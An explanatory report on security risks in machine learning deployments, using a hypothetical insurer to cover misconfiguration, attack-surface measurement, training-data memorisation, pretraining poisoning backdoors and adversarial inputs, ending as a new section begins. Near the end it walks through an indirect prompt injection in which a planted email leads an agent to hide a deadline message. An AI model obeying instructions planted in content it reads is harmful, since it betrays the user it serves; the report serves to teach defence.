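# Design and configuration vulnerabilities in complex machine learning deployments, and the shortage of machine learning security expertise

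## What a deployed machine learning system consists of and how it can be set up wrongly

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until they reproduce patterns in example data. The weights make up a model, which in practice is a file. To use the model, someone has to put the file on a server, feed it inputs, send its outputs somewhere useful and choose the settings of all the software involved. A deployment is a model in use together with the software, data, hardware and settings around it. Deployment security concerns the ways outsiders can read, alter or misuse any part of a deployment.

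Most research papers in the field study the model alone, under laboratory conditions, according to *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier predicted that most attackers would instead target the software around the model. Researchers had already made a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun. Schneier pointed out that an intruder who gets into the computer can achieve the same result with far less work by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun", and that hardening the model against trick objects would not prevent this. He based his prediction on an analogy with encryption, where attackers usually exploit the surrounding software rather than the mathematics, and not on a count of attacks. He also acknowledged that tricking a model through its ordinary interface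 is safer for the attacker than breaking in, and may scale better.

### One claim, followed through the system

Suppose a home insurer runs two models. The first is a classifier that reads each new claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. The insurer automatically pays claims that score below 0.2 and sends the rest to its staff. The second is a large language model, which continues a text with likely words. The insurer rents it from an outside provider to run a chat assistant that answers customers' questions.

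The classifier begins in the data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects ten years of past claims, cleans them and trains the model. The insurer's staff downloaded a ready-made model from a public site and trained it further on their own claims to produce the model file they now use. The download crossed a trust boundary, a point where a system needs to check data or commands before accepting them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides hosted language models into layers separated by five such boundaries, one of which is the supply chain. The insurer's system has all five. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) treats the supplier of a model as a possible attacker who provides a crafted file to otherwise unmodified server software. For this reason, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in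 five countries, advises companies to inspect imported models in a separate zone before running them on their own networks.

A policyholder with a burst pipe uploads her plumber's estimate to the insurer's website and asks the assistant when she will get her money. Both messages reach the gateway, software that routes requests to several models and usually holds the keys needed to access them. The gateway checks that she has logged in, limits how many requests she can send, and passes the claim to the classifier and the question to the assistant. The gateway is the boundary between client and service, so everything an outside caller sends or learns passes through it. Zhou and colleagues count response times and numerical scores among the things a caller learns.

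Gateways are also sensitive because the encryption that protects a message in transit usually ends there. As *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) explains, this lets a gateway's operator read prompts, credentials and replies. A malicious or badly configured gateway can send the question to a cheaper model, or alter the answer, and still return a normal-looking response. The paper cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers of this kind, in which researchers found malicious code inserted into replies, access to decoy credentials and one transfer out of a wallet they controlled.

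The claim then goes to the inference server, software that loads a model and answers requests over a network. The server runs the classifier on the claim and returns 0.12, so the system will pay.

The customer's question takes a longer route, because the rented language model has no information about her and the insurer's software must first assemble a text for it. This text contains the insurer's standing instructions, then her question, then passages from the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for material the model can use in its answer. Here the store holds policy wordings, old letters and the plumber's estimate. A trust boundary separates what the insurer, the customer and third parties wrote. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces this boundary, because the model receives all of the text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments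 that language models process. A sentence addressed to the assistant in the plumber's estimate therefore reaches the model in the same form as an instruction from the insurer.

Software engineers have long had a rule against mixing data with control instructions. In *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) told designers to keep the two strictly apart and never to process instructions from untrusted sources. Programmers can follow this rule with database queries, but nobody yet has a complete way to follow it with a language model.

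Sending the text to the provider crosses the last two boundaries. One is between the insurer and the provider. The insurer hands over customer data and receives an answer, along with the provider's unverified report of which model ran and how many tokens it used. The other is between the insurer and the provider's other customers. Requests from different customers share the same machines and can affect one another's response times, which can sometimes leak information.

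The assistant can also use tools, which are functions that let a model act on other systems. The insurer has given it tools to look up a claim, book an assessor and release an emergency payment of up to £500. It looks up the claim and tells the customer to expect the money on Friday. Monitoring software records the exchange. Once staff have closed the claim, the record returns to the data pipeline as training data for next year's classifier, so anyone who files enough claims has a small influence on the next model.

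### Flaws, bugs, settings and defaults

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The insurer's attack surface includes the upload form, the chat box, the site that supplied the original model and the login page of the monitoring software. It also includes the plumber, although he has never visited the insurer's website, and any unused functions. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system does not need, such as a model's ability to read images when the application uses only text.

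A design flaw is a weakness in the plan for a system that remains even when the code works as intended. The insurer's lookup tool opens whichever claim number the assistant gives it. The plan relied on the assistant to request only the customer's own claim, so a customer who types in a neighbour's number may get the neighbour's file. Coding the same plan more carefully would not fix the flaw. Arce and colleagues list the general mistake of establishing who a user is but not checking what that user may do.

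An implementation bug is a mistake in code that makes it do something its programmers did not intend. For example, the design correctly limits the retrieval store to returning the customer's own letters, but a programmer's clean-up step strips leading zeros from policy numbers, so the holders of policies 0731 and 731 see each other's letters.

NIST's *configuration settings* entry defines a setting roughly as anything in hardware or software that someone can change and that affects how the system works or how secure it is. A misconfiguration is a setting, chosen or left in place by the operator, that makes sound software unsafe where it is used. During a test, an engineer at the insurer opened the inference server's management port to the whole internet so that a contractor could load a new model from home. Nobody closed it, and anyone who finds the port can now replace the classifier. ETSI's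 standard requires a new review of the threats whenever a setting or configuration option is added or changed, so it would have required one when the engineer opened the port.

A default is the value a setting has if nobody changes it. Whether a default is harmful depends on where the system is used. The insurer's monitoring software keeps the full text of every chat forever unless someone sets a limit. No one did, so the whole IT department can read a log containing several years of customers' remarks about their health and debts.

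Some cases are hard to classify as either design or configuration flaws. Qdrant makes open-source database software that can serve as a retrieval store. By default, a self-hosted copy accepts requests on every network interface without a password, and Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* guide states that such installations "are not secure" until the operator changes the settings. Qdrant's cloud version has authentication on by default. The quick-start command for new users launches the unsecured version, with a warning printed beneath the command. This is convenient and does little harm on a laptop behind a firewall, but if the insurer runs the same command on a public server, anyone can access the customer letters.

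The unsafe setting is both a misconfiguration and a design flaw. It fits the definition of a misconfiguration because the operator had a warning and left the value in place. But the maker chose that value, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter lists a close relative, the default administrator password, among design flaws. The two classifications suggest different repairs, since the insurer can change its own setting today, but only the maker can change the default for future installations.

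According to NIST's *misconfiguration* entry, the institute usually counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, but under one of its validation programmes the word covers only software flaws. Two tallies of "vulnerabilities" may therefore differ in whether they include configuration problems.

### Two meanings of "inference"

In machine learning, "inference" means running a trained model on an input to get an output, whereas in ordinary English and in privacy research it means drawing a conclusion. ETSI uses both senses in a single list of definitions, where a machine learning model "generates an inference" and, in an attack called model inversion, an adversary "infers" sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs.

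One aim of an attacker is to make the model produce a false output. For example, a fraudster could add a line to an estimate so that the classifier scores an invented flood at 0.05, or get in through the open port and swap the labels for "pay" and "refer". Both attacks damage the system's integrity, which is its protection against unauthorised change.

The second aim is to learn something hidden, which damages confidentiality. Models tend to be more confident about inputs that resemble their training data. An outsider who can see the classifier's scores could submit a made-up claim with a neighbour's details, notice an unusually confident answer and conclude that the neighbour once filed a similar claim. Researchers call this membership inference. The conclusion may be wrong, since the model could be confident only because such claims are common, but even a wrong conclusion can harm the neighbour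 if a landlord or lender believes it. Conclusions about the system itself can also be wrong, because a language model pressed to reveal its instructions can make some up.

Faulty settings can help with both aims, and this report covers both. Where the difference matters, "model inference" means running the model, and "attacker's inference" means the conclusion an outsider draws, whether true or false.

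### Two professions

A machine learning engineer usually knows where the training data came from, what a score of 0.12 means and on which inputs the model does badly. A security engineer usually knows how to restrict accounts and networks, how to keep software patched and what an intruder is likely to try next. In many companies, machine learning engineers hand the model over to people who run servers. Gupta and Galinkin (2020), in *Green Lighting ML*, argue that many vulnerabilities arise at this hand-off because the people who deploy the model often do not know its details, concentrate on keeping the service up and are unfamiliar with threats specific to machine learning. Their short workshop paper does not measure how many vulnerabilities arise this way.

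The insurer's classifier shows how a fault can slip through even when everyone does their job properly. The data scientists had it return scores to six decimal places, which helped them choose the payment threshold. The security engineer approved the interface after confirming that it required a login and encrypted its traffic. But precise scores make it easier to search for an input that changes the decision and to guess at the training data, which is why NSA and its partners advise returning only the minimum the task needs. The plumber's estimate is similar. The security team has no objection because it passes the virus scanner, and the machine learning team sees it as more text for the retrieval store.

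With so many people involved, it is harder to say whose job such a check is. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the process of building and running models, shows nineteen job roles that may contribute to a secure system, and only one has "security" in its title. Interviews suggest that knowledge is patchy. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners often confuse machine learning security with unrelated threats. Standards bodies have started to define the combination of machine learning and security skills needed. ETSI requires AI security training that fits each employee's role, and NIST has published a list of knowledge and skills for AI security in its cybersecurity workforce framework.

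### Three claims and the evidence for them

Three claims about deployments are at issue. The first is that complex deployments have a larger attack surface, because each added component, connection or setting gives attackers another possible target. The second is that wrong settings lead to false outputs or let outsiders infer information they are not authorized to have. The third is that too few people understand both machine learning and security to prevent this. The NSA guidance opens by stating that secure deployment requires careful setup and configuration, which depend on the system's complexity, the infrastructure and resources such as technical expertise. This opening links the three subjects but does not assert any of the three claims.

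A complex system may still have every setting right. Even where experts are scarce, the faults may have another cause, and Patel and colleagues name a plausible one, the pressure to release models quickly. For example, an insurer that skipped its security review to meet a launch date would gain little from hiring a better reviewer.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

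| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How possible routes and states multiply as parts and settings increase | Whether attackers use them |
| Experiments | That a given setting or design causes a given failure | How common the setting is in practice |
| Code audits and CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) | Which faults exist in widely used software | Faults in one company's settings, which the catalogue rarely covers |
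| Internet scans | Exposure: how many servers anyone can reach from the public internet | Whether a reachable server is exploitable or holds anything of value |
| Honeypots (decoy servers that record what attackers do) | What attackers try | Whether they succeed against real targets |
| Incident reports | That a fault led to actual harm | Everything that victims missed or kept quiet |
| Interviews and surveys | What practitioners know, or say they know | Whether missing knowledge caused any particular fault |
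| Tests of remedies | Whether training, safer defaults or automated checks reduce faults | Whether the effect lasts outside the test |

Research effort is also uneven. Zhou and colleagues sorted 120 studies of language model services by the security goal at stake. Some 44% dealt mainly with whether the model follows its policy. Another 13% dealt mainly with whether customers get the model they pay for, whether the service stays available at a predictable cost, or whether anyone can be held to account. The true imbalance is probably larger, because they only sampled the work on model behaviour but aimed to cover every other goal comprehensively. They also found that researchers test defences on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

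## The theoretical case that more parts and settings enlarge the attack surface

The idea that complexity weakens security is much older than today's machine learning services. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing the parts of a computer system that control access to information. The first, *economy of mechanism*, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted ways into a system, so someone has to find them by inspecting the software line by line, which is feasible only if there is not much of it. For example, the insurer's customers would complain if an error locked them out of their accounts, but they wouldn't notice an error that let them open another customer's file, because they would never try to.

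A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, restates the point that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. A textbook chapter, InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, adds that when components interact less, programmers have to write fewer checks for the data that passes between them.

Possible connections multiply faster than parts, since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six parts of the insurer's system (the data pipeline, the gateway, the inference server, the chat assistant, the retrieval store and the monitoring software) have 15 possible connections, and twelve parts would have 66. The insurer uses only seven of its 15. The gateway passes claims to the inference server, questions to the assistant and uploaded documents to the store. The assistant searches the store and sends its chats to the monitoring software, which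 feeds the pipeline, which supplies models to the inference server. The 66 is also a maximum, and twelve parts that communicated only through the gateway would need just 11 connections. But even an unused connection takes some work, because somebody has to confirm that it is closed.

Saltzer and Schroeder based their principles on experience, at a time when nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They treated a departure from a principle as a warning sign, not as proof that something was wrong.

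### Weighing each way in

Simply counting connections gives the same importance to one that carries opening hours as to one that carries payment orders. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) call such counting naive and misleading for this reason and propose a weighted sum instead.

They start by listing what makes up the attack surface: the functions through which data enters or leaves, and the channels (such as network connections) and stored data (such as files) that both the system and the attacker can reach. The list includes functions that receive outside data only through another function. They then divide each item's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights the attacker must obtain. Finally, they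 add up the ratios separately for functions, channels and data.

Invented scores from 1 to 5 illustrate this for the insurer. The function that loads a new model scores 5 for damage, because whoever controls it decides which claims the insurer pays. When only an administrator on the internal network could call it, its effort score was also 5, so it contributed 5/5 = 1 to the total. When the engineer opened the management port to the whole internet, the effort score fell to 1 and the contribution rose to 5, an increase of 4. Adding twenty internal status pages, each with a damage score of 1 and an effort score of 5, would also have increased the total by 4, because each page would contribute 0.2.

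*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes the earlier measurements that led to this method. Michael Howard of Microsoft and two colleagues listed twenty Windows features that attackers often used, weighted them by expert judgement and added them up for seven versions. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which matched what people believed about the versions and how they had fared against computer worms such as Code Red. Manadhata and Wing then counted fourteen kinds of feature in four versions of Linux, and the results matched the reputation of one version, Debian, for being more secure. This is weak support because the researchers chose the features from the history of attacks and already knew the reputations. The 2007 method replaced the hand-picked features with general rules, and Manadhata and colleagues checked its steps by surveying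 twenty system administrators and examining two years of Microsoft's security bulletins.

The metric is suitable only for comparing similar systems. The insurer could use it to compare two versions of its gateway, but not to compare its system with a hospital's. A large total means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort, or do more damage with them, but not that the software has many vulnerabilities. Large software nearly always has some vulnerabilities, which is why Manadhata and Wing recommend a small surface even to developers who write good code.

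The metric is an imperfect fit for machine learning. It leaves out side channels, such as information leaked through response times. It also scores stored data by type, ranking a file above a Windows registry entry because only the file can contain executable code. A plain-text document would rank low by that logic, yet a language model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction.

### Connections and settings that nobody planned

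To apply the metric, the insurer needs a complete list of what connects to what. Machine learning makes this list hard to draw up, for reasons described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. The paper is about technical debt, the future maintenance work that a team takes on when it builds something quickly. It estimates that machine learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system. The rest would be *glue code*, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

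Some connections appear without anyone's approval. Sculley and colleagues call a program that uses a model's output without the model team's knowledge an *undeclared consumer*. Suppose the insurer's marketing team finds the fraud scores in a log and starts using them to decide who gets a renewal discount. An attacker who manipulates a score now also changes prices. The discount offers also become an exit point that appears on no diagram, because a customer who compares them can draw conclusions about scores the fraud team believed were private.

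Parts of a system can also affect each other through the model itself. A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. The Google engineers named this *entanglement* and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Entanglement also affects settings that people chose by hand. The insurer's staff picked the payment threshold of 0.2 for last year's classifier. If retraining lowers the scores in general, the threshold becomes a misconfiguration even though nobody changed it. A suspicious flood claim that would have scored 0.25 may now score 0.15, and the insurer pays it without review.

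Sculley and colleagues use the term *configuration debt* for the burden of settings that a team adds without much care. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, and any of them may contain a mistake. They observed that researchers and engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought and may see no need to test it. Settings also constrain one another. For example, using one input may rule out another because the two together would be too slow. Twelve on/off settings have 4,096 combinations, and forty have more than a trillion, which is too many to test. Old experimental code paths that engineers switch on and off with settings cause similar trouble. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

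The Google paper is about how hard systems are to maintain, and it draws on experience without measuring how often such mistakes occur. Many of them would only waste computing time. The link to security comes from work on ordinary networks. In *Configuration Management and Security*, Bellovin and Bush (2009) argue that managing settings properly is vital to protecting computers and networks, and that the problems are especially acute in large installations.

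In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning assess the security of a generic system by looking for what could go wrong at each of its nine components, from raw data through training to the model's outputs. They found 78 risks. Some involve an attacker, who might plant false examples in the training data. Others are design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce. One risk is that a model's output returns to it as input, which could happen to the insurer if the records it collects for next year's classifier include this year's decisions.

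The count of 78 risks depends on how finely the authors divided the system and which risks they thought of, and it does not measure how likely each one is. None of the nine components is a gateway, a retrieval store or a tool, so an analyst who applied the method to the insurer's whole deployment would list more risks. Reviewers would then have more to examine, but the attack surface would be larger only where an outsider could reach the added components.

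### The chance that something is set wrongly

More settings can make it more likely that at least one is wrong. Suppose the insurer has 12 security settings, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31%. With 40 settings, it is about 70%. If the chance per setting were 1%, these figures would be about 11% and 33%. Both rates are assumptions, and measured rates have to come from evidence such as internet scans.

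The errors are probably not independent, because operators often copy settings from a shared source. Suppose the insurer took all twelve values from one template, which is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of at least one error falls to 3%, but any error means that all twelve settings are wrong. The average number of wrong settings is 0.36 whether or not the errors are independent.

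The difference is larger across many companies. If 1,000 insurers each made independent errors, about 306 would have at least one wrong setting, usually only one, and an attacker would have to find it at each company. If all 1,000 had copied the same template, there would be a 97% chance that none had an error and a 3% chance that one attack worked against them all.

The calculation also assumes that one wrong setting is enough to let an attacker in. Often the attacker needs two, such as an open port and a missing password. If the twelve settings form six such pairs and errors are independent, both settings in a given pair are wrong with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, and the chance that this happens in at least one pair is about 0.5%. But a single default can cause both errors, as it does in a self-hosted Qdrant database. If every pair shares a default, the chance rises to 1 − 0.97^6,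 about 17%.

| How the twelve settings work | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|
| One error is enough; errors are independent | 31% |
| One error is enough; all values come from one template | 3% |
| An attacker needs both errors in a pair; errors are independent | 0.5% |
| An attacker needs both errors in a pair; each pair shares a default | 17% |

Every row has the same number of settings and the same error rate, but the results differ about sixtyfold because of how the settings back one another up and where their values came from.

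### How two safe parts can be unsafe together

McGraw and colleagues call security an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and not to any one part. The best support for this comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users and developed attacks on them. The vulnerabilities they found often lay in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed these vulnerabilities.

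In one pattern, a model that should have blocked invalid inputs let them through, and later models then processed data outside the range they could handle. An input crafted by an attacker compromised the whole system, while one that was merely unusual made the later models and code behave unpredictably, which revealed information that could help an attacker prepare the next attempt. Evtimov and colleagues use the word "often" but do not name the systems or count the flaws.

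The insurer could create such a flaw by joining two careful designs. Its classifier returns no score when it cannot read a document, which is safer than guessing. Its payment program pays any claim with a score below 0.2, which is sound as long as every claim has a score. The code that joins them records a missing score as zero. A fraudster can then get paid by uploading a photograph too blurred to read, without fooling the classifier. Each part is safe only for certain inputs, so a connection is safe only if the first part's output always meets the second part's requirements. Here the payment program needs a score for every claim, but the classifier produces one only for readable documents.

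Checking every pair of parts may still not be enough. Suppose the assistant can read a customer's file, read documents from strangers, and use a booking tool that can email any address. A hostile sentence in a stranger's document might then persuade the assistant to email the file to an outsider. This attack would fail if any one of the three abilities were missing, so a check of each pair could miss it. Doubling the number of parts from six to twelve raises the number of possible groups of three from 20 to 220.

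Even an improvement to one part can weaken the whole system. Sculley and colleagues point out that combinations of models often work well because the models make different mistakes. If the insurer runs two fraud checks that each miss 10% of false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false claims get past both. Suppose the insurer then replaces one check with a version that misses only 5%, but the other check misses all of those claims too. Then 5% get past both, five times as many as before.

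Interactions between parts can also help the defender. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even when they know every component and setting, so a system can defend itself by refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones. They also recommend having several models check one another and putting separate defences in front of a model. Separate defences add parts to the system, but they speed up repairs because engineers can change them without touching the model. Replacing the model may be slow because other programs can depend on its old outputs, and a known vulnerability may stay open in the meantime.

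### Which kind of complexity counts

Adding a gateway can shrink the attack surface. Suppose five of the insurer's services accept requests straight from the internet, each with a damage score of 3 and an effort score of 1, for a total of 15. The insurer then puts a gateway in front of them that requires a login, which raises the effort score for each service to 3 and lowers their combined total to 5. The gateway itself adds another 5, because it holds the keys to everything (damage 5) and anyone can reach its login page (effort 1). The new total is 10, although the system has one more part. If someone later switches off the login check, the services return to their old scores and the total rises to 20, which is higher than it was without the gateway.

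Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles conflict on whether to put a gateway in front of everything. *Complete mediation*, the rule that a system should check every access to every object, favours a gateway. *Least common mechanism*, the rule that users should share as little machinery as possible, counts against one, because a fault in shared machinery can expose everyone who uses it.

At the other extreme, a part that no outsider can reach adds nothing to the attack surface, however complicated it is. But outsiders can reach some parts that have no public port. The insurer's data pipeline has none, but it takes in records of closed claims, which contain text written by customers. A single setting can also expose an internal part, as with the open management port.

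The number of parts is therefore a poor measure of the complexity that matters. Adding the gateway lowered the total attack surface, and opening the port raised it without adding a part. Lines of code are also a poor measure, since a long program that prints reports for logged-in staff may add less to the surface than a short function that releases payments when a chat assistant calls it. Code length matters most in the programs that enforce protection, because reviewers have to read those in full.

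The theoretical argument supports measuring the attack surface differently, by counting the interfaces that an outsider can reach, directly or through data that other parts pass along, and weighting each by the privileges behind it and the effort needed to reach it. Settings count to the extent that a wrong value would open an interface, add a privilege or remove a check. The insurer could shrink its attack surface by lowering the assistant's £500 payment limit, without removing any components. Switching to a larger language model doesn't change the attack surface by this measure unless the new model accepts more kinds of input or gets more tools. Only experiments can show whether size or capability in itself makes a model easier to attack.

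## Experiments on whether larger and more capable models are easier to attack

A model is more complex if it has more parameters (weights), if it accepts more types of input, such as images as well as text, or if its operator connects it to more tools and outside data. Extra parameters alone do not enlarge the attack surface, as measured by interfaces and privileges, but they can affect how easily an attack succeeds. In experiments, larger models leak more of their training data but are not consistently easier or harder to fool.

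### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. If the insurer trained a language model on its old letters, someone who typed the opening of a letter might get the rest of it, including another customer's medical details.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how the risk of training data extraction changes with model size. The study tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. Each model was given the opening of a passage from the collection, and the passage counted as extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Every tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share by about 19 percentage points. Longer openings also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450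 for the largest model. The sample overrepresented passages that are repeated in the training data, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more passages only because they are better at guessing what comes next. They gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones.

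Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found the same trend within six families of models, but memorisation rates differed by up to 100 times between families. OLMo 3 models memorised a smaller share of their training data than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set. A company that wants less memorisation may therefore gain more by switching to another family than by choosing a smaller model. Commercial models also memorise training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce two entire novels almost word for word.

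*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates passages that a model has memorised from those it could have predicted from common or similar text. Larger models reproduce more passages of both kinds, but the memorised share generally falls with size. For names and similar items of four tokens, up to 90% of the apparent cases of memorisation were not genuine. An outsider who extracts a plausible name from the insurer's model could therefore be wrong to conclude that the person is in the insurer's files.

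### Planted training data

In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker may want a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

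Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

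One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need to see a sentence fewer times before they memorise it. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. By this reasoning, the added danger comes from collecting more outside data rather than from the extra parameters, which don't protect against it.

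The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data when Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training of an existing model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. If the insurer's classifier behaves the same way, adding more years of honest claims would do little to weaken the effect of claims a fraudster had planted.

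Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this. Two later studies did, with different results:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived clean later training in tool-using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.
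- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it shifted the preferences of models with 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters by about 19 percentage points each. After instruction training, 7.4 points remained in the small model and 2.6 in the large one, even though the large one had seen about 20 times as much planted text.

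Graf and colleagues planted an open preference rather than a hidden trigger, so the two results do not contradict each other. But neither shows that larger models in general retain the effects of poisoning more strongly.

### Altered inputs and the law of robustness

An attacker can also alter the input, rather than the training data, until the model gives a wrong answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on classifiers they built from two families of language models. The Pythia family ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In the main attack, a program added ten tokens to the end of each input and kept changing them to push the classifier towards a mistake.

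The effect of size depended on the task. When the classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection but used more computing power. At every size they studied, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues beyond the sizes studied, attacking very large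 models might eventually take more computing power than defending them.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect small models to be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small, an attacker has to alter an input a lot to change the result. For n training examples that each consist of d numbers, and a model with p parameters, the law states that

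L ≥ roughly (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of randomness in the correct answers, and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ².

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 past claims with 50 numbers each, so nd is 5 million. Dividing nd by the number of parameters and taking the square root gives 5 for a classifier with 200,000 parameters and 1 for one with 5 million. If both fit the data equally closely, the minimum possible L is five times as high for the smaller classifier.

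A simple construction shows where nd comes from. Data can be fitted smoothly by placing a gentle bump at each training example, whose height equals that example's label. Recording each bump's position takes d numbers, so n bumps take about nd. The proof shows that no other design can use far fewer parameters. The chance that one particular smooth function matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), and a model with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring smaller factors. One of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L², which means that L must be at least about √(nd/p), as in the law.

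The result depends on several assumptions:

- The correct answers contain some randomness, and the model fits the training data more closely than this randomness should allow. A team that stops training earlier avoids the bound.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all of them. This holds for some idealised distributions, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.
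- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.

The law sets a minimum size for a robust model but does not imply that every large model is robust. It covers small numerical changes to an input, such as slightly altered pixels, and not attacks that use newly written sentences. Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the law to real images highly speculative. Howe's experiments are compatible with the law, since extra parameters did not reliably protect a model until adversarial training made use of them. The bump construction also suggests a privacy risk, because a model of that kind stores the position of every training example.

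### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is the name for attacks that work like a hostile sentence in the plumber's estimate, by placing instructions in text that a language model will process. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example that works as follows:

1. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails.
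2. The assistant calls its email tool, which returns the contents of the inbox. One message looks like marketing but comes from the attacker.
3. The software adds the messages to the text that the model is working on. The attacker's message contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary.
4. The model follows this instruction as if it were part of the job and calls the tool that marks the email as read.
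5. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Making a model larger can change only how often it follows an attacker's instructions. New input types and data sources, such as a retrieval store where an attacker can plant a document, give the attacker more ways to deliver those instructions, and new tools increase the harm that following them can cause.

Images are one such channel. Dziemian and colleagues included eight scenarios in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. The attacker's text appeared in places such as a sidebar or an advertisement. Three of the thirteen models could not read images, so the researchers could not run these scenarios on them. Similarly, a note taped to the wall beside a burst pipe could pass instructions to the insurer's assistant only if the assistant can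 read photographs.

### Whether more capable models resist injection better

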